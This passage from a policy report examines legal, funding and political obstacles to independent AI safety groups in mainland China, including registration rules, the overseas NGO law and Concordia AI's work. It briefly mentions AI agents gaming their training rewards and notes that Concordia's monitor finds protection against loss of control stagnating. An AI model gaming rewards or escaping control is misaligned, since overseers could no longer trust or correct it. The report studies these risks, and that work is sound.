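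Ten people starting an AI safety group in China would probably set up a university centre if they had a professor, or a company if they did not. Either way, China would have ten more people working on AI safety but no new registered nonprofit.

### Registering as a company

Environmental, labour, health and legal aid groups that could not find a supervisory unit have registered as consultancies or other small businesses since the 1990s, and others have not registered at all. Deng Guosheng, a scholar of nonprofits at Tsinghua University, described the official attitude to unregistered groups as one of "no recognition, no banning, no intervention", as long as the groups did not threaten state security or social stability. The sociologist Anthony Spires, who studied grassroots groups in the 2000s, explained that local officials put up with them because they avoided political demands and provided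 services that the officials would otherwise have been blamed for neglecting.

This research predates the tighter controls under Xi, and officials may be less tolerant now. It also applies only partly to AI safety, because a group that finds a dangerous ability in a Chinese model creates work for officials, whereas one that looks after people with HIV does work the local health bureau would otherwise have to do.

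The best-known example of the risks of registering as a company is Gongmeng, or the Open Constitution Initiative, a legal aid and research group in Beijing. In July 2009 the tax authorities ordered it to pay about 1.4 million yuan, largely because they said it owed tax on a grant from Yale University. The civil affairs bureau then shut down its research centre as an unregistered organisation. Gongmeng had taken on some of the most sensitive legal cases in the country, so a group that tests AI models would be much less likely to provoke such a response. But the case shows that the authorities can use a nonprofit's company status against it, by treating a grant as undeclared income and research in the public interest as the work of an illegal organisation.

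Being a company also has more routine drawbacks. A company cannot raise donations from the public. It misses out on the government contracts that the Ministry of Civil Affairs' *社会组织评估管理办法* (2026) encourages officials to give to highly rated nonprofits. Its owners could also, in principle, sell it to a developer, whereas nobody owns a nonprofit. An evaluator whose reputation rests on its independence would have to reassure people about its ownership, perhaps by naming its shareholders and promising to reinvest its profits.

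A business founded to study loss of control could also gradually move away from that work, because paying customers mostly want help with filing. After two years, it could mainly be preparing question banks on political content.

### A filter or a ban

The number of social organisations registered in China is a reason to doubt that registration rules explain the shortage of independent AI safety organisations. China had 779,800 registered social organisations at the end of September 2026, according to Zhu Gaoxiang (2026), in *截至9月底全国共有4万余家“为老服务”类社会组织*. About 43,900 of them served the elderly. The rules clearly do not forbid nonprofits, and most of the requirements are not onerous; for example, the capital required to register a local association is less than the price of a good workstation.

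The total is weak evidence about AI safety, however, because it includes a vast number of schools, care homes, hobby clubs and trade bodies, and many organisations that government departments helped to found. The state openly wants more care for the elderly. It has also been closing organisations faster than it registers them, and the total has fallen from around 890,000 at the end of 2022. Many of the closures were probably private kindergartens and dormant associations, so the fall is not necessarily a sign of repression.

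Official refusal rates can miss founders who give up before applying. The Shenzhen Civil Affairs Bureau approved all 945 permit applications it received in its own name in 2025. The figure covers every kind of permit, including changes to existing ones, and Shenzhen may be unusually welcoming. Still, no office that makes real decisions approves everything unless someone has already screened the applications. Founders may drop a plan after a discouraging phone call, or never find a supervisory unit and so never apply.

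The evidence therefore supports calling the registration rules a filter, but a filter can admit hundreds of thousands of organisations and still keep out nearly all of one kind. An AI safety group seems likely to be stopped because it works across technical and policy subjects, may want foreign contacts, could embarrass important companies, and would not make any department's job easier. A purely technical group led by a well-known professor would have a much better chance. The rules probably do more to explain why China has no organisation like METR than why it has few small research institutes, which could register if their founders saw any advantage over staying at a university.

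We would learn more from a documented attempt to register than from the regulations, but nobody seems to have published an account of an AI safety group applying in China. The ten researchers could ask Beijing's science commission to be their supervisory unit, approach a second body if it declined, and also try to register directly. The replies would show whether the obstacle was the subject, the lack of a willing sponsor, or a practical matter such as their office lease. One refusal would not prove much, because it might be due to the paperwork. A successful registration would be stronger evidence, especially if the group then published a critical report on a large Chinese developer and passed its next annual inspection.

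In the meantime, an easier check would be to search China's public register of social organisations for bodies whose stated purpose includes AI safety or model testing, then look up who founded them. If private citizens founded several, the legal explanation would be much weaker. If ministries, state institutes and large companies founded them all, it would remain plausible, but the result would be the same if no private group had ever applied.

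## Whether the overseas NGO law shuts out foreign funding

Most philanthropic money for AI safety is American, so a Chinese group that could not find a donor at home might look abroad. China's overseas NGO law, which governs how money from foreign nonprofits may enter the country, does not ban foreign grants, but it puts the police in charge of overseeing them. It also cuts off many of the groups that would most need the money.

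### What the law requires

The law took effect in January 2017. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, was its main drafter, according to NPC Observer, a website that follows China's legislature. Foreign nonprofits had previously come under the Ministry of Civil Affairs, but most could not or would not comply with its rules. The online magazine ChinaFile explains in *What is the Foreign NGO Law* that only 29 had registered an office with the ministry by 2015, and that many others operated as companies.

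The law, in its official English translation, defines an overseas NGO as a foundation, social group, think tank or other nonprofit, nongovernmental organisation legally established outside the mainland. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) in Washington confirms that this includes organisations from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. A safety group that registered in Hong Kong to avoid the mainland's rules for domestic nonprofits would therefore come under this law if it ran a project in Shenzhen.

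An overseas NGO has two legal ways to work in the mainland. The first is to open a representative office. The organisation must have been active abroad for more than two years, and it needs a supervisory unit from an official list. It can then apply to the provincial police, who have 60 days to decide. Each year the office sends its supervisory unit a plan of its projects and spending, and it must have its accounts audited in China. It may not raise funds or recruit members there.

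The other way is a temporary activity, which can last up to a year and needs a Chinese partner but not a supervisory unit. The partner must be a state body, a "people's organisation" such as the Party-led Women's Federation, a public institution or a registered social organisation. Companies do not qualify. The partner files the papers with the police at least 15 days before the activity starts, and must file again if it is to run for longer than a year. In theory the partner is only informing the police, but according to ICNL's *FAQ*, the police can delay a filing by asking for more documents. They can also stop an activity that they think threatens national security or China's interests.

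A foreign nonprofit must send all its money through its mainland office's registered bank account or, for a temporary activity, its Chinese partner's. If it has used neither route, it may not pay anyone in the mainland to work on its behalf, openly or covertly, and Chinese organisations and individuals may not take such money. If they do so knowingly, the police can confiscate it and, in serious cases, detain those directly responsible for up to ten days. The foreign nonprofit may be banned from the mainland for five years, but a Chinese researcher who takes the money risks more than the foreign grantmaker does.

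The rules also make it hard to fund individuals. ChinaFile concludes that a foreign nonprofit without an office in China cannot lawfully give someone there a grant, even to travel to a workshop abroad, unless the money goes through a Chinese partner. This matters for AI safety because Western funders often bring people into the field with small fellowships and travel grants.

Overseas NGOs may work in fields including science and education, but they may not carry out or finance profit-making or political activities. The law does not define "political", so policy research is again the doubtful case. Testing whether a model can write malware is plainly science, but a study of how China should regulate its developers could be treated as political. The law also allows up to 15 days' detention for publishing information that "harms national interests". An official could try to use that clause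 to suppress a foreign-funded report on a leading Chinese model.

### The exception for universities and research institutes

Article 53 lets foreign schools, hospitals, academic organisations and research institutes in natural science and engineering cooperate with their Chinese counterparts under other state regulations. ChinaFile takes this to mean that they don't have to register an office or file a temporary activity if the Chinese side is an organisation of the same type. ICNL is more cautious, saying that the article suggests an exemption but doesn't state one. The bans on political activity and on threatening national security still apply.

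A joint project between the University of California, Berkeley and Tsinghua on detecting deceptive models would be a straightforward case, but a project with METR would be harder. METR does technical research, so it might count as an engineering institute, but it is also the kind of nonprofit the law was written to cover. A Chinese university wanting to work with METR would probably ask the police first, or file a temporary activity to be safe.

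The exception is much less useful to a foundation, which is neither a school nor a research institute. It could give the money to Berkeley, which could then work with Tsinghua. If Berkeley spent the grant on its own staff and computing, the foundation would face little risk. If Berkeley passed most of it on to Tsinghua, the police might conclude that the foundation was covertly financing work in China. Article 53 therefore protects some technical collaboration on AI safety but does not clearly protect foreign grants for it.

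### A $500,000 grant

Whether a Beijing group that tests frontier models can take a grant from an American foundation depends more on the group's legal form than on its research. A grant of $500,000, or about 3.5 million yuan, might pay a small team for two years.

The foundation could open a representative office, though few foundations would go to this trouble for one grant. The office would need a supervisory unit, and the China Association for Science and Technology, which is on the official list, would be an obvious one to ask. But the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026) says such units are often reluctant, because the law is vague about their duties and they worry about liability for a foreign nonprofit's activities. Once the office was open, the foundation would have to put the grant in its plan for the following year. The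 Conference Board's *China Granting Made Easy* warns that donors who use a registered office need to know what they want to fund a full year ahead.

Opening a representative office would make more sense for a funder that planned to support Chinese AI safety for a decade, and parts of Shanghai have recently made this easier. Since January 2026 the authorities in the Lin-gang Special Area have themselves been able to act as the supervisory unit for technology organisations, and they also offer subsidies and help with access to the international internet. The foundation could instead use an intermediary such as Give2Asia, which already has an office and passes on other donors' grants. Give2Asia considers this the least burdensome route, though it sells the service. The intermediary's supervisory unit and the police would still have to accept a project on AI safety.

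A temporary activity would be quicker if the group had registered as a social organisation, because it could then act as the Chinese partner itself. It would give the police its agreement with the foundation, a budget, proof of where the money came from and its bank details. It would also need any approvals its supervisory unit required. Calling the $500,000 a donation would not avoid the filing. ChinaFile cites guidance from Beijing Normal University's Charity Law Center that a foreign nonprofit without an office must file a temporary activity to donate to a programme in China.

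The one-year limit on temporary activities is awkward but manageable. About a third of those filed between January and November 2017 lasted 11 or 12 months, so a year of model testing would not look unusual. But the group would have to file again for the second year, and might struggle to hire good researchers without knowing whether the money would continue.

If the group had registered as a company, it could not be the partner. ICNL reports that unregistered groups and groups registered as businesses are ineligible for foreign funding under the law, and that many foreign nonprofits have confirmed they can no longer legally support such partners. This affects AI safety because people who want to start an independent group in China have good reasons to register it as a company.

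The foundation would probably find it easiest to give the money to a university. Public universities are public institutions, so they can be partners, and ICNL's *Nonprofit Law in China* (2025) notes that public institutions frequently receive foreign grants. A large university is likely to have staff who know how to file. American tax rules also favour an established recipient. A private foundation that gives abroad must normally either show that the recipient is equivalent to an American charity or monitor how it spends the money, and a company would struggle to show equivalence. But the $500,000 would go to a professor's laboratory, under the university's control, and the independent group would benefit only if the professor hired its members or paid it for some of the work.

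The last possibility is a commercial contract. The police ministry has issued no written guidance on contracts with companies, but officials familiar with the law told ChinaFile that foreign nonprofits may buy "reasonable" services from companies, such as help arranging a meeting, but may not use a contract to make a "covert grant". The police decide whether a contract is a covert grant, and may consider whether the service's value is clear. A fixed price for testing five named models and delivering a report would be easier to defend than $500,000 for "research support". Even so, $500,000 is a large sum compared with the cost of organising a meeting, and the foundation would be wise to get quotes from other testers first.

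A contract of this kind would pay for tests, but the group could not spend the money on questions it chose itself. The law covers only nonprofits, so an American company could buy the same tests without having to follow it. If that company were an AI developer, the group would depend on the industry it was supposed to assess.

### Offices and activities since 2017

Overseas NGOs had 305 representative offices in mainland China at the end of 2017 and 524 two years later (Li, 2020, *Registered overseas NGOs increase on mainland*). Growth then slowed, with 611 offices in July 2022, by ChinaFile's count, and 728 in March 2026. New registrations have picked up since the pandemic. Morgan Lewis counted 62 in 2025, the most in five years, including 15 in Shanghai.

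Temporary activities are more common than offices. An annual report from the police ministry, summarised by China Development Brief, counted 4,018 of them, probably by the end of 2021. It also listed 631 offices, slightly more than ChinaFile found six months later, perhaps because ChinaFile left out offices that had closed. About half of the offices worked in the economic field. Education, disaster relief, health and environmental protection were the next most common fields.

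Many of these organisations are trade and industry associations, which most people wouldn't think of as NGOs. Such associations made up nearly 80 per cent of the offices that opened in 2021, according to ChinaFile's *The Major Questions About China's Foreign NGO Law Are Now Settled* (2022). A Conventus Law article by a partner at the Chinese law firm JunHe lists the American Heart Association and two accountancy bodies, ACCA and CPA Australia, among the well-known organisations that registered in 2024. About half of all temporary activities had some connection with education, and groups from Hong Kong started about half of them.

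None of these counts has a category for AI, so an AI project could be listed under "education" or "science", perhaps as a conference or a university exchange. ChinaFile also stopped updating its database in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, so it would have missed nearly all of the recent interest in AI safety. The figures show that the law allows a good deal of foreign nonprofit work, most of it uncontroversial, but not whether it allows work on AI safety.

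Refusals are also hard to count. In May 2019 ChinaFile knew of no group that the police had explicitly refused to register. But as with domestic nonprofits, groups that cannot find a supervisory unit never get to apply. According to ChinaFile's 2022 review, the law also lets local officials enforce unspoken limits on which groups may register and what they may work on. A foundation interested in AI safety could therefore be turned away without anyone recording a refusal.

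### The funders' own reasons for caution

Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, is openly interested in China. It has advertised for a China specialist to fund work that helps Chinese researchers contribute to AI safety or supports cooperation with China on it. A version on the jobs site Jobera asks for fluent Mandarin and mentions forums like the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. In May 2026, ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* reported that Coefficient was set to fund more work on AI and US-China relations.

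This does not commit Coefficient to funding organisations in mainland China. It could support Chinese contributions by paying a British nonprofit to host Chinese scientists, or support cooperation by funding research in Washington. When ChinaTalk described Coefficient's record, it gave the example of CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies China from the United States.

Coefficient also has political reasons to be careful. It is hiring grantmakers to help build coalitions for AI policy in the United States, where opponents could use a grant to a Beijing laboratory to discredit its other work. The risk is probably growing. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* that when Concordia AI staff visited OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026 to discuss cooperation on AI risks, the Trump administration was considering new disclosure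 requirements for American companies that use Chinese models. A foundation that paid for safety research in China could expect hostile questions too, even if it had broken no law.

American export controls add legal work. They can apply to advanced chips, some software and unpublished technical information, though not to money itself. Guidance from SMU, a university in Texas, advises American universities to check prospective Chinese partners against lists of restricted parties, and warns that it is not always clear who the other party to an agreement really is. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put BAAI, the Beijing developer that brings Chinese and foreign scientists together, on its Entity List. American suppliers now need a licence to send it controlled technology. The listing does not by itself prohibit donations to BAAI, but many foundations would decide against making one.

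Some safety research could also help a developer make its models more dangerous. Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk that learning to test a model for a capability may indirectly help people build that capability. He still wants to strengthen Chinese testing, because he thinks Chinese companies' tests for frontier risks are far behind American ones, and he believes the two sides could share fairly high-level information about methods. A funder that agreed with him might pay a Chinese group to run tests that are already public, which would be less risky than paying it to invent new ones.

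Finally, a foreign grant can harm the people who receive it. ICNL reports that the authorities closely monitor Chinese groups with foreign funding and sometimes harass them, and that Chinese media regularly accuse foreign NGOs of undermining national security. Some people in China reportedly already suspect that AI safety is a Western attempt to hold the country back. They could cite an American grant as evidence, so a funder might decide against making one to protect the group as well as itself.

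### Whether the law or the caution comes first

The law bars an overseas foundation from giving an ordinary grant to an independent group registered as a company, even if the foundation wants to fund it. The foundation could hire the group under a contract, but only if the police accepted that it was buying a real service. A registered nonprofit could take the money with the right filings, but very few AI safety groups are likely to be registered as nonprofits.

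For universities, funders' caution is probably a bigger obstacle than the overseas NGO law. Universities frequently use the legal route for foreign funding, and technical research on model safety falls within a permitted field. If American foundations have given little to Chinese university groups, the law alone does not explain it. This conclusion is tentative because officials may have unwritten objections to foreign funding for AI that they do not have for fields such as public health.

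The two obstacles are connected. Funders worry about harming Chinese researchers partly because the law gives the police power over anyone who takes foreign money. China also used the law at least once when relations with Washington were bad. Soon after China announced sanctions on five American NGOs in response to a 2019 US law on Hong Kong, its foreign ministry announced the first penalty under the overseas NGO law against an American group, Asia Catalyst. A foundation considering a three-year project in Beijing has to consider what relations between the two governments might be like in the third year.

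Tsinghua's AI safety hub could provide some evidence, since its money reportedly came from outside both the government and the university. If the donor is a foreign nonprofit without an office in China, the university should have filed a temporary activity, and the police ministry publishes information about these on its website. Such a filing would show that foreign money for AI safety can reach at least a leading university. If the donor is Chinese, or a foreign company, the hub would provide no evidence about this law.

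Funders could also say how many Chinese proposals they had received, how many they had rejected, and whether the reason was Chinese law, American politics or the quality of the work. A more direct test would be for an American foundation to ask the Lin-gang authorities to supervise an office for AI safety grants. The authorities are trying to attract foreign technology organisations, so a refusal would be good evidence that the problem was AI safety as a subject. If they agreed and American foundations still stayed away, it would be much harder to blame the law.

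## Concordia AI and the political room for independent groups

Concordia AI, or Anyuan (安远) in Chinese, is the closest thing mainland China has to the independent safety organisations of Berkeley and London. It is based in Beijing and works on the catastrophic risks of AI, and it publishes test results that Chinese developers would probably prefer it not to publish. Its history gives some idea of what the authorities will tolerate. They have treated people who criticised the state's own use of AI, or who gathered sensitive information for foreigners, much more harshly.

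### How Concordia began

Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, came to AI safety with unusually good connections. He had been an investment banker at J.P. Morgan, according to SCAI. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he first worked on AI at Tsinghua University about ten years ago, when the Go-playing program AlphaGo made him wonder how societies would govern the technology. He then became an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began at Oxford. Around 2019, he advised OpenAI on how to release GPT-2, an early language model. He also wrote the Chinese version of OpenAI's charter, according to the Centre.

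After returning to Beijing, Tse helped BAAI draw up one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution. He founded Concordia at around the same time. Few people in China were then working on AI safety. The Carnegie Endowment traces Chinese interest in the subject to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s.

Much of Concordia's early work was teaching. It ran what a staff member called China's first lecture series on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Speakers included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The staff member wrote in *Does China have AI alignment resources*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, that Concordia translated articles into Chinese to attract an audience. Concordia also organised a fellowship for newcomers, co-hosted a day of safety talks at BAAI's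 annual conference in June 2023, and attended the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain that November.

### What Concordia does now

Concordia's best-known publication is its annual report, *State of AI Safety in China*. The first edition, published in 2023, described Chinese technical safety research as more advanced than only a year earlier, according to *New report on the state of AI safety in China*. Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that the 2025 edition found about 31 Chinese groups with at least a few papers on AI safety, mainly in Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong. A fourth edition followed in July 2026.

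Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, had just over 700 subscribers in early 2024, including people in AI companies, governments and the media. Recent issues have covered Chinese experts' drafts of an AI law, China's new AI export controls, and how DeepSeek tries to stop its agents from gaming their training rewards. Most of this coverage draws on Chinese documents that few foreigners would otherwise find. Concordia also runs a risk monitor that tests frontier models, including DeepSeek's.

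Concordia's work with companies is less visible. Tse says that it helps leading AI laboratories and companies write safety frameworks, and it co-wrote one with Shanghai AI Laboratory. It also sits on national standards committees and advises government bodies. Tse could not think of a close American equivalent when Labenz asked for one. Labenz suggested FAR.AI, which also organises international meetings, but Tse said Concordia was more involved in national policy and standards.

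Every summer, Concordia holds a safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's biggest AI gathering. According to Concordia, the speakers in July 2024 included the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Gao Wen, who heads another large state-backed laboratory. Bengio and Zhou returned in 2026 for a forum that covered open model weights and AI systems that improve themselves. Officials would be unlikely to give Concordia such a prominent slot every year if they distrusted it.

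Concordia also hosts and joins "Track II" talks, in which experts from rival countries discuss problems without formally representing their governments. Kwan Yee Ng, who leads its international work, used to work at Peking University with Wang Jisi, one of China's best-known scholars of international relations. She also helped write an international scientific report on AI safety backed by 30 countries, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*.

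Ng and Tse took these conversations to the United States in autumn 2026. They briefed technical staff at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October, met technology companies in New York and Washington, and attended an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley. Maxwell, drawing on a Politico report, writes that the discussions covered Chinese research, safety concerns and the possibility of an internationally coordinated slowdown in AI development. American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did.

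Concordia's leaders evidently felt able to discuss a slowdown with an American developer only a month after China's foreign ministry had rejected the idea, and to tell a journalist about the discussion. That is quite a lot of freedom, although discussing a slowdown abroad is much safer than demanding one at home.

### How independent it is

Concordia calls itself a certified social enterprise. China has no such legal category, and both companies and registered nonprofits can obtain certification, so the label does not show how Concordia is registered. It is probably a company, since the Centre for the Governance of AI still lists Tse as the head of "Concordia Consulting", and consulting fees are the only income Concordia mentioned in its 2024 conflict-of-interest declaration. If it is a company, the overseas NGO law would prevent its Beijing office from taking an ordinary grant from an American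 foundation.

Tse founded Concordia and still runs it, so its leader is probably chosen more independently than a university centre's. But its public descriptions of itself do not name its owners or a board. If it is a company, China's public business register should list its shareholders, which would at least show whether a developer or a state investor holds a stake.

The 2024 declaration also gives few details about Concordia's funding. Concordia said then that no government or political group funded it, and that it had received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It did not name the companies, give any amounts, or say whether they included developers whose models it might assess. It also did not say whether it received donations. Concordia may have good reasons for protecting its clients' privacy, but readers cannot tell whether developers provide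 5 per cent of its income or 95 per cent. If they provide 95 per cent, Concordia is not an independent safety organisation as defined here.

Concordia's staff numbers are similarly unclear. At least five people have put their names to its reports and newsletters since 2024, but it may have more staff. In late 2025 it posted an advertisement, *Researcher, AI x Biosecurity*, for a part-time researcher on AI and biological risks who would spend at least 70 per cent of the year in Beijing. The advertisement appeared on the effective altruism movement's main website, so Concordia does not seem to worry much about being associated with a movement that others have called toxic in China.

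Concordia has many open-weight Chinese models to test, so it depends less on access to models than on access to people. Its seats on standards committees, its forum in Shanghai and its consultations with officials all depend on invitations that could be withdrawn. By 2024 it was a deputy chief expert on the safety committee of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which gives it influence over companies but also a reason to stay on good terms with them. Tse has remarked that the technology and policy worlds are much more intertwined in Chinese cities than in America, and Concordia is a good example.

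The authorities could close Concordia, as they could any Chinese organisation. There is no public sign that anyone has blocked its findings, but outsiders might not hear about a report that was stopped privately. Concordia's choice of whom to criticise may be more revealing. In a *Time* opinion piece, "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.", Tse accused American policymakers of using China as an excuse for a "reckless race to the bottom". The argument is a strong one, and he may well believe it, but it also suits the Chinese government. Concordia has not published anything as sharp about a Chinese ministry, at least in the work it promotes to foreign readers.

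Concordia seems to control its own research, but it has not disclosed how much it depends on industry for income. Its independence would be much easier to judge if it published a one-page breakdown of its income by type of client.

### The groups that did not grow

In April 2023, Lao Mein, a LessWrong user living in China, gave a gloomy description of the field in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (Lao Mein, 2023). According to the post, the online forums consisted mostly of expatriates and people outside the country, who translated Western ideas or repeated them in English. The only significant organisation was Anyuan, which recruited and educated people but did no research. One other group did technical alignment work, funded entirely by its founder.

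That group was CSAGI, founded by Zhu Xiaohu. It tried to use mathematical logic to understand "ontological crises", which may occur when an AI system's picture of the world changes so much that its original goals no longer make sense. For example, a system with the goal of protecting "people" might come to understand the world in a way that leaves nothing quite corresponding to that word. The problem is abstract and has no obvious customer. CSAGI's website went offline, and one of its members blamed the group's slow progress on a lack of money and expertise. It does not seem to have become an established organisation since.

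The founder had not managed to navigate Western nonprofit funding. Lao Mein could not work out why Chinese effective altruists had not paid for the research either, but thought each side had assumed the other would get in touch if money was needed. Nothing in the account suggests that officials obstructed CSAGI. It seems to have failed as small groups with obscure projects and no fundraiser often do, including many in California.

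When Lao Mein told his coworkers about the risks of AI, they typically found the subject interesting and said they might change jobs if a company paid well for safety work. Then they went back to what they were doing. One commenter fairly complained that the post had almost no evidence behind it. Another, who had left China in 2015, reported giving an interview about AI safety to *Sanlian Life Weekly*, a major Chinese magazine. The article got more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments. So even in 2023, it was possible to discuss the dangers of AI with a large Chinese audience.

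Concordia has since moved from teaching into testing models and advising developers, and dozens of research groups now publish on AI safety. But most of these newer groups belong to universities or the state. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, for example, answers to the city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology, according to Beijing Normal University. A new group in Hong Kong is closer to the Western model. In a funding application on the website Manifund, it reported more than 400 newsletter subscribers and monthly reading groups of 20 to 25 people, and said it had sent the Hong Kong government its views on a five-year plan. However, it operates under Hong Kong's laws, and no other mainland organisation seems to have built a public record like Concordia's.

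### Work that the authorities tolerate

Chinese leaders have made it much easier to talk about AI risk. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the subject gained legitimacy in 2023, when prominent Chinese scientists attended the Bletchley summit and signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Late that year Gao Wen, who had briefed Xi on AI in 2018, raised the possibility of human extinction in newspapers run by the Party's propaganda department and main training school. In January 2025, one of China's seven most senior officials warned the World Economic Forum in Davos about unrestrained competition in AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). That July, Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference that humanity should always control AI, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reported.

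Xi himself gave the keynote at the next conference, in July 2026. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, this was a sign of how much importance the government now attaches to AI. Xi called for keeping AI under human control, so Chinese researchers who want to study loss of control can now quote the president in their grant applications. Safety was prominent throughout the conference, according to Sixth Tone, and Tse noticed more discussion of the danger frontier models pose to critical infrastructure.

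Concordia has used this freedom to publish unflattering results. It tested how reliably DeepSeek's models refuse dangerous questions about biology. In May 2026 it reported that protection against loss of control was stagnating across the models it monitors, even as safeguards against misuse improved. Two months later it launched a new version of its risk monitor at the conference where Xi had spoken. If the earlier results had seriously angered anyone powerful, the organisers could easily have dropped Concordia from the programme.

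Criticising commercial uses of AI is also fairly safe. In 2019 Guo Bing, a law professor, sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou that had started requiring face scans from season-ticket holders. He won, and the court ordered the park to delete his facial data. The Chinese press covered the case widely and, for the most part, sympathetically. An AI safety group could probably expect similar tolerance if it criticised a careless company without suggesting that a regulator had failed. Criticising Alibaba or DeepSeek may be riskier, because they have more support in government than a wildlife park does.

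### Work that is risky

Gathering information for foreigners about Chinese AI companies is more dangerous, though it is close to what Concordia does every week. In March 2023 the authorities raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for prospective business partners, and detained five Chinese employees. The city's statistics bureau later fined the firm about $1.5 million for conducting surveys without approval. Mintz said in 2025 that all five employees were free. Police also questioned staff at the Shanghai office of the consultancy Bain. In May 2023 they raided several offices of Capvision, which arranged paid interviews between its clients and industry experts, and state television accused it of helping foreigners get sensitive information.

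These were all licensed companies, so registering as a company evidently does not protect an organisation whose work worries the security services. It does not protect a successful AI developer either. Wang reports that the authorities barred executives of Manus, which makes AI agents, from leaving China while investigating its sale to Meta, and eventually blocked the deal.

Unlike these consultancies, Concordia takes most of what it tells foreigners from public documents, and it publishes its analysis where anyone, including the Ministry of State Security, can read it. Capvision's clients were paying for non-public information. The risk to a safety group would rise sharply if it learned something confidential about a Chinese laboratory, such as unpublished test results, and then mentioned it in a private briefing in San Francisco. A revised counter-espionage law, in force since July 2023,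 makes that risk harder to judge because it covers documents and data related to "national security and interests" without clearly defining them.

Reporting dangerous flaws raises a similar problem. In 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe vulnerability in Log4j, free software used on servers worldwide, and followed standard practice among security researchers by reporting it to the American foundation that maintains the software. China's industry ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well. Chinese rules also restrict sharing undisclosed software flaws with foreigners other than the product's maker.

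It is unclear whether these rules apply to a method for bypassing a chatbot's safeguards. But suppose a Beijing group found that a Chinese model with downloadable weights gave real help with making a pathogen. People worldwide would already be running the model, so foreign governments would need to know quickly. The group would be wise to tell the Chinese authorities first and wait for their permission, which might take days or never come.

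The security services' growing interest in AI could further reduce the political room for independent groups. In September 2026, China's minister of state security published an essay on six principal risks of AI, including a threat to the country's political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Attention from a ministry responsible for counterintelligence makes these risks more respectable to study, but it may also make the details more sensitive to share.

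### Work that nobody does

No group on the mainland openly campaigns against the state's use of AI. The treatment of Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, helps to explain why. The authorities silenced her after she criticised the national online identity system, even though she was commenting on a government proposal and not leading a movement. Guo Bing had earlier won a case over facial recognition, but it was against a wildlife park, not the state.

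People without Lao's status have even less room. Wang describes a man who went to a Halloween parade in Shanghai in 2023 dressed as a surveillance camera. Police questioned him, and the public never found out what happened to him. The next year, the city restricted Halloween celebrations to designated venues.

Most AI safety groups do not work on surveillance, so one could exaggerate the importance of these cases. But the boundary would matter to a safety group that wanted to examine how the police or the army used AI, or whether a ministry had ignored a warning. Some of the worst accidents with advanced AI could happen inside government systems, and a Chinese organisation would have to leave those to the government.

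Nobody in China seems to have campaigned publicly for a slowdown either. American groups organise petitions, lobby politicians and sometimes protest outside AI companies' offices. A Chinese campaign would be opposing official policy, even if it quoted the security minister's warnings. People may have held back because they are afraid, because they disagree with a slowdown, or because they reasonably believe that a private conversation with an official would achieve more than a petition.

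Grading Chinese developers on their conduct, as the Future of Life Institute does, would be less clearly forbidden, but no mainland group has made this its main work. Concordia scores how models behave in tests. Grading a company would mean judging whether its managers had kept their promises, and those managers could complain to officials who want the company to succeed. The authorities might tolerate such grading if a Chinese group relied on published documents and avoided calling anyone reckless. This is probably the most useful activity among those that the available cases don't show to be either allowed or forbidden.

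### How much one organisation can prove

Concordia may be an exception. Tse had worked with OpenAI, Oxford researchers and BAAI before most Chinese officials had heard of AI safety, and few other founders could match his contacts. He also started early, when a small group discussing a hypothetical technology was unlikely to alarm anyone. Officials may be happy to have one polite organisation that can explain China to foreigners, and see no need for a second. If so, Concordia's survival is poor evidence of other groups' chances.

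Concordia is politically safe largely because it is useful to the government. In its English reports, it argues that China takes the risks of AI seriously, which Chinese diplomats also want foreigners to believe. Grassroots groups in the 2000s survived in much the same way, by being useful to the government.

Still, Concordia has studied catastrophic risks and published bad results about Chinese models for years, so a blanket ban on private organisations doing such work cannot explain why China has so few of them. Concordia has even become more prominent since Xi took up the subject. Most of its work also needs no secret or privileged information. A second group could test open-weight models, translate technical papers or compare companies' published policies without Tse's contacts, although its results might get less attention at first.

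The political limits probably explain why China has no campaigners against government AI, and why any safety group there has to be careful about what it tells foreigners. They are a weaker explanation for why there are not five or ten organisations doing expert work like Concordia's. Lao Mein's coworkers said they would consider working on AI safety if somebody paid them, and did not say they were afraid to.

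## Whether Chinese donors and science funders could pay

Chinese charities received about 151 billion yuan ($20.6 billion) in money and goods in 2023, according to *Giving China 2024*, by Tsinghua University's Institute for Philanthropy and the charity data provider Yishan Data. The estimate covers gifts to social organisations and the Red Cross. Companies gave 115.6 billion yuan, or 76.6 per cent, and individuals gave 33.9 billion, according to EconoTimes. Healthcare received the most (Liu, 2025, *Chinese charitable donations total 151b in 2023*). Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan, just under a tenth of the total.

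Giving has probably fallen since then. Caixin's *China’s Corporate Giving Falls as Philanthropy Shifts Beyond Cash* (2026) puts the total for 2024 at 126 billion yuan, 8.7 per cent less than the year before and the fourth fall in a row. This figure can't be compared directly with the 151 billion because it comes from a different series, which implies about 138 billion yuan for 2023. Companies are also cutting cash gifts and offering logistics and technology instead. A safety group could use free computing, but the companies with the most to spare develop AI models themselves.

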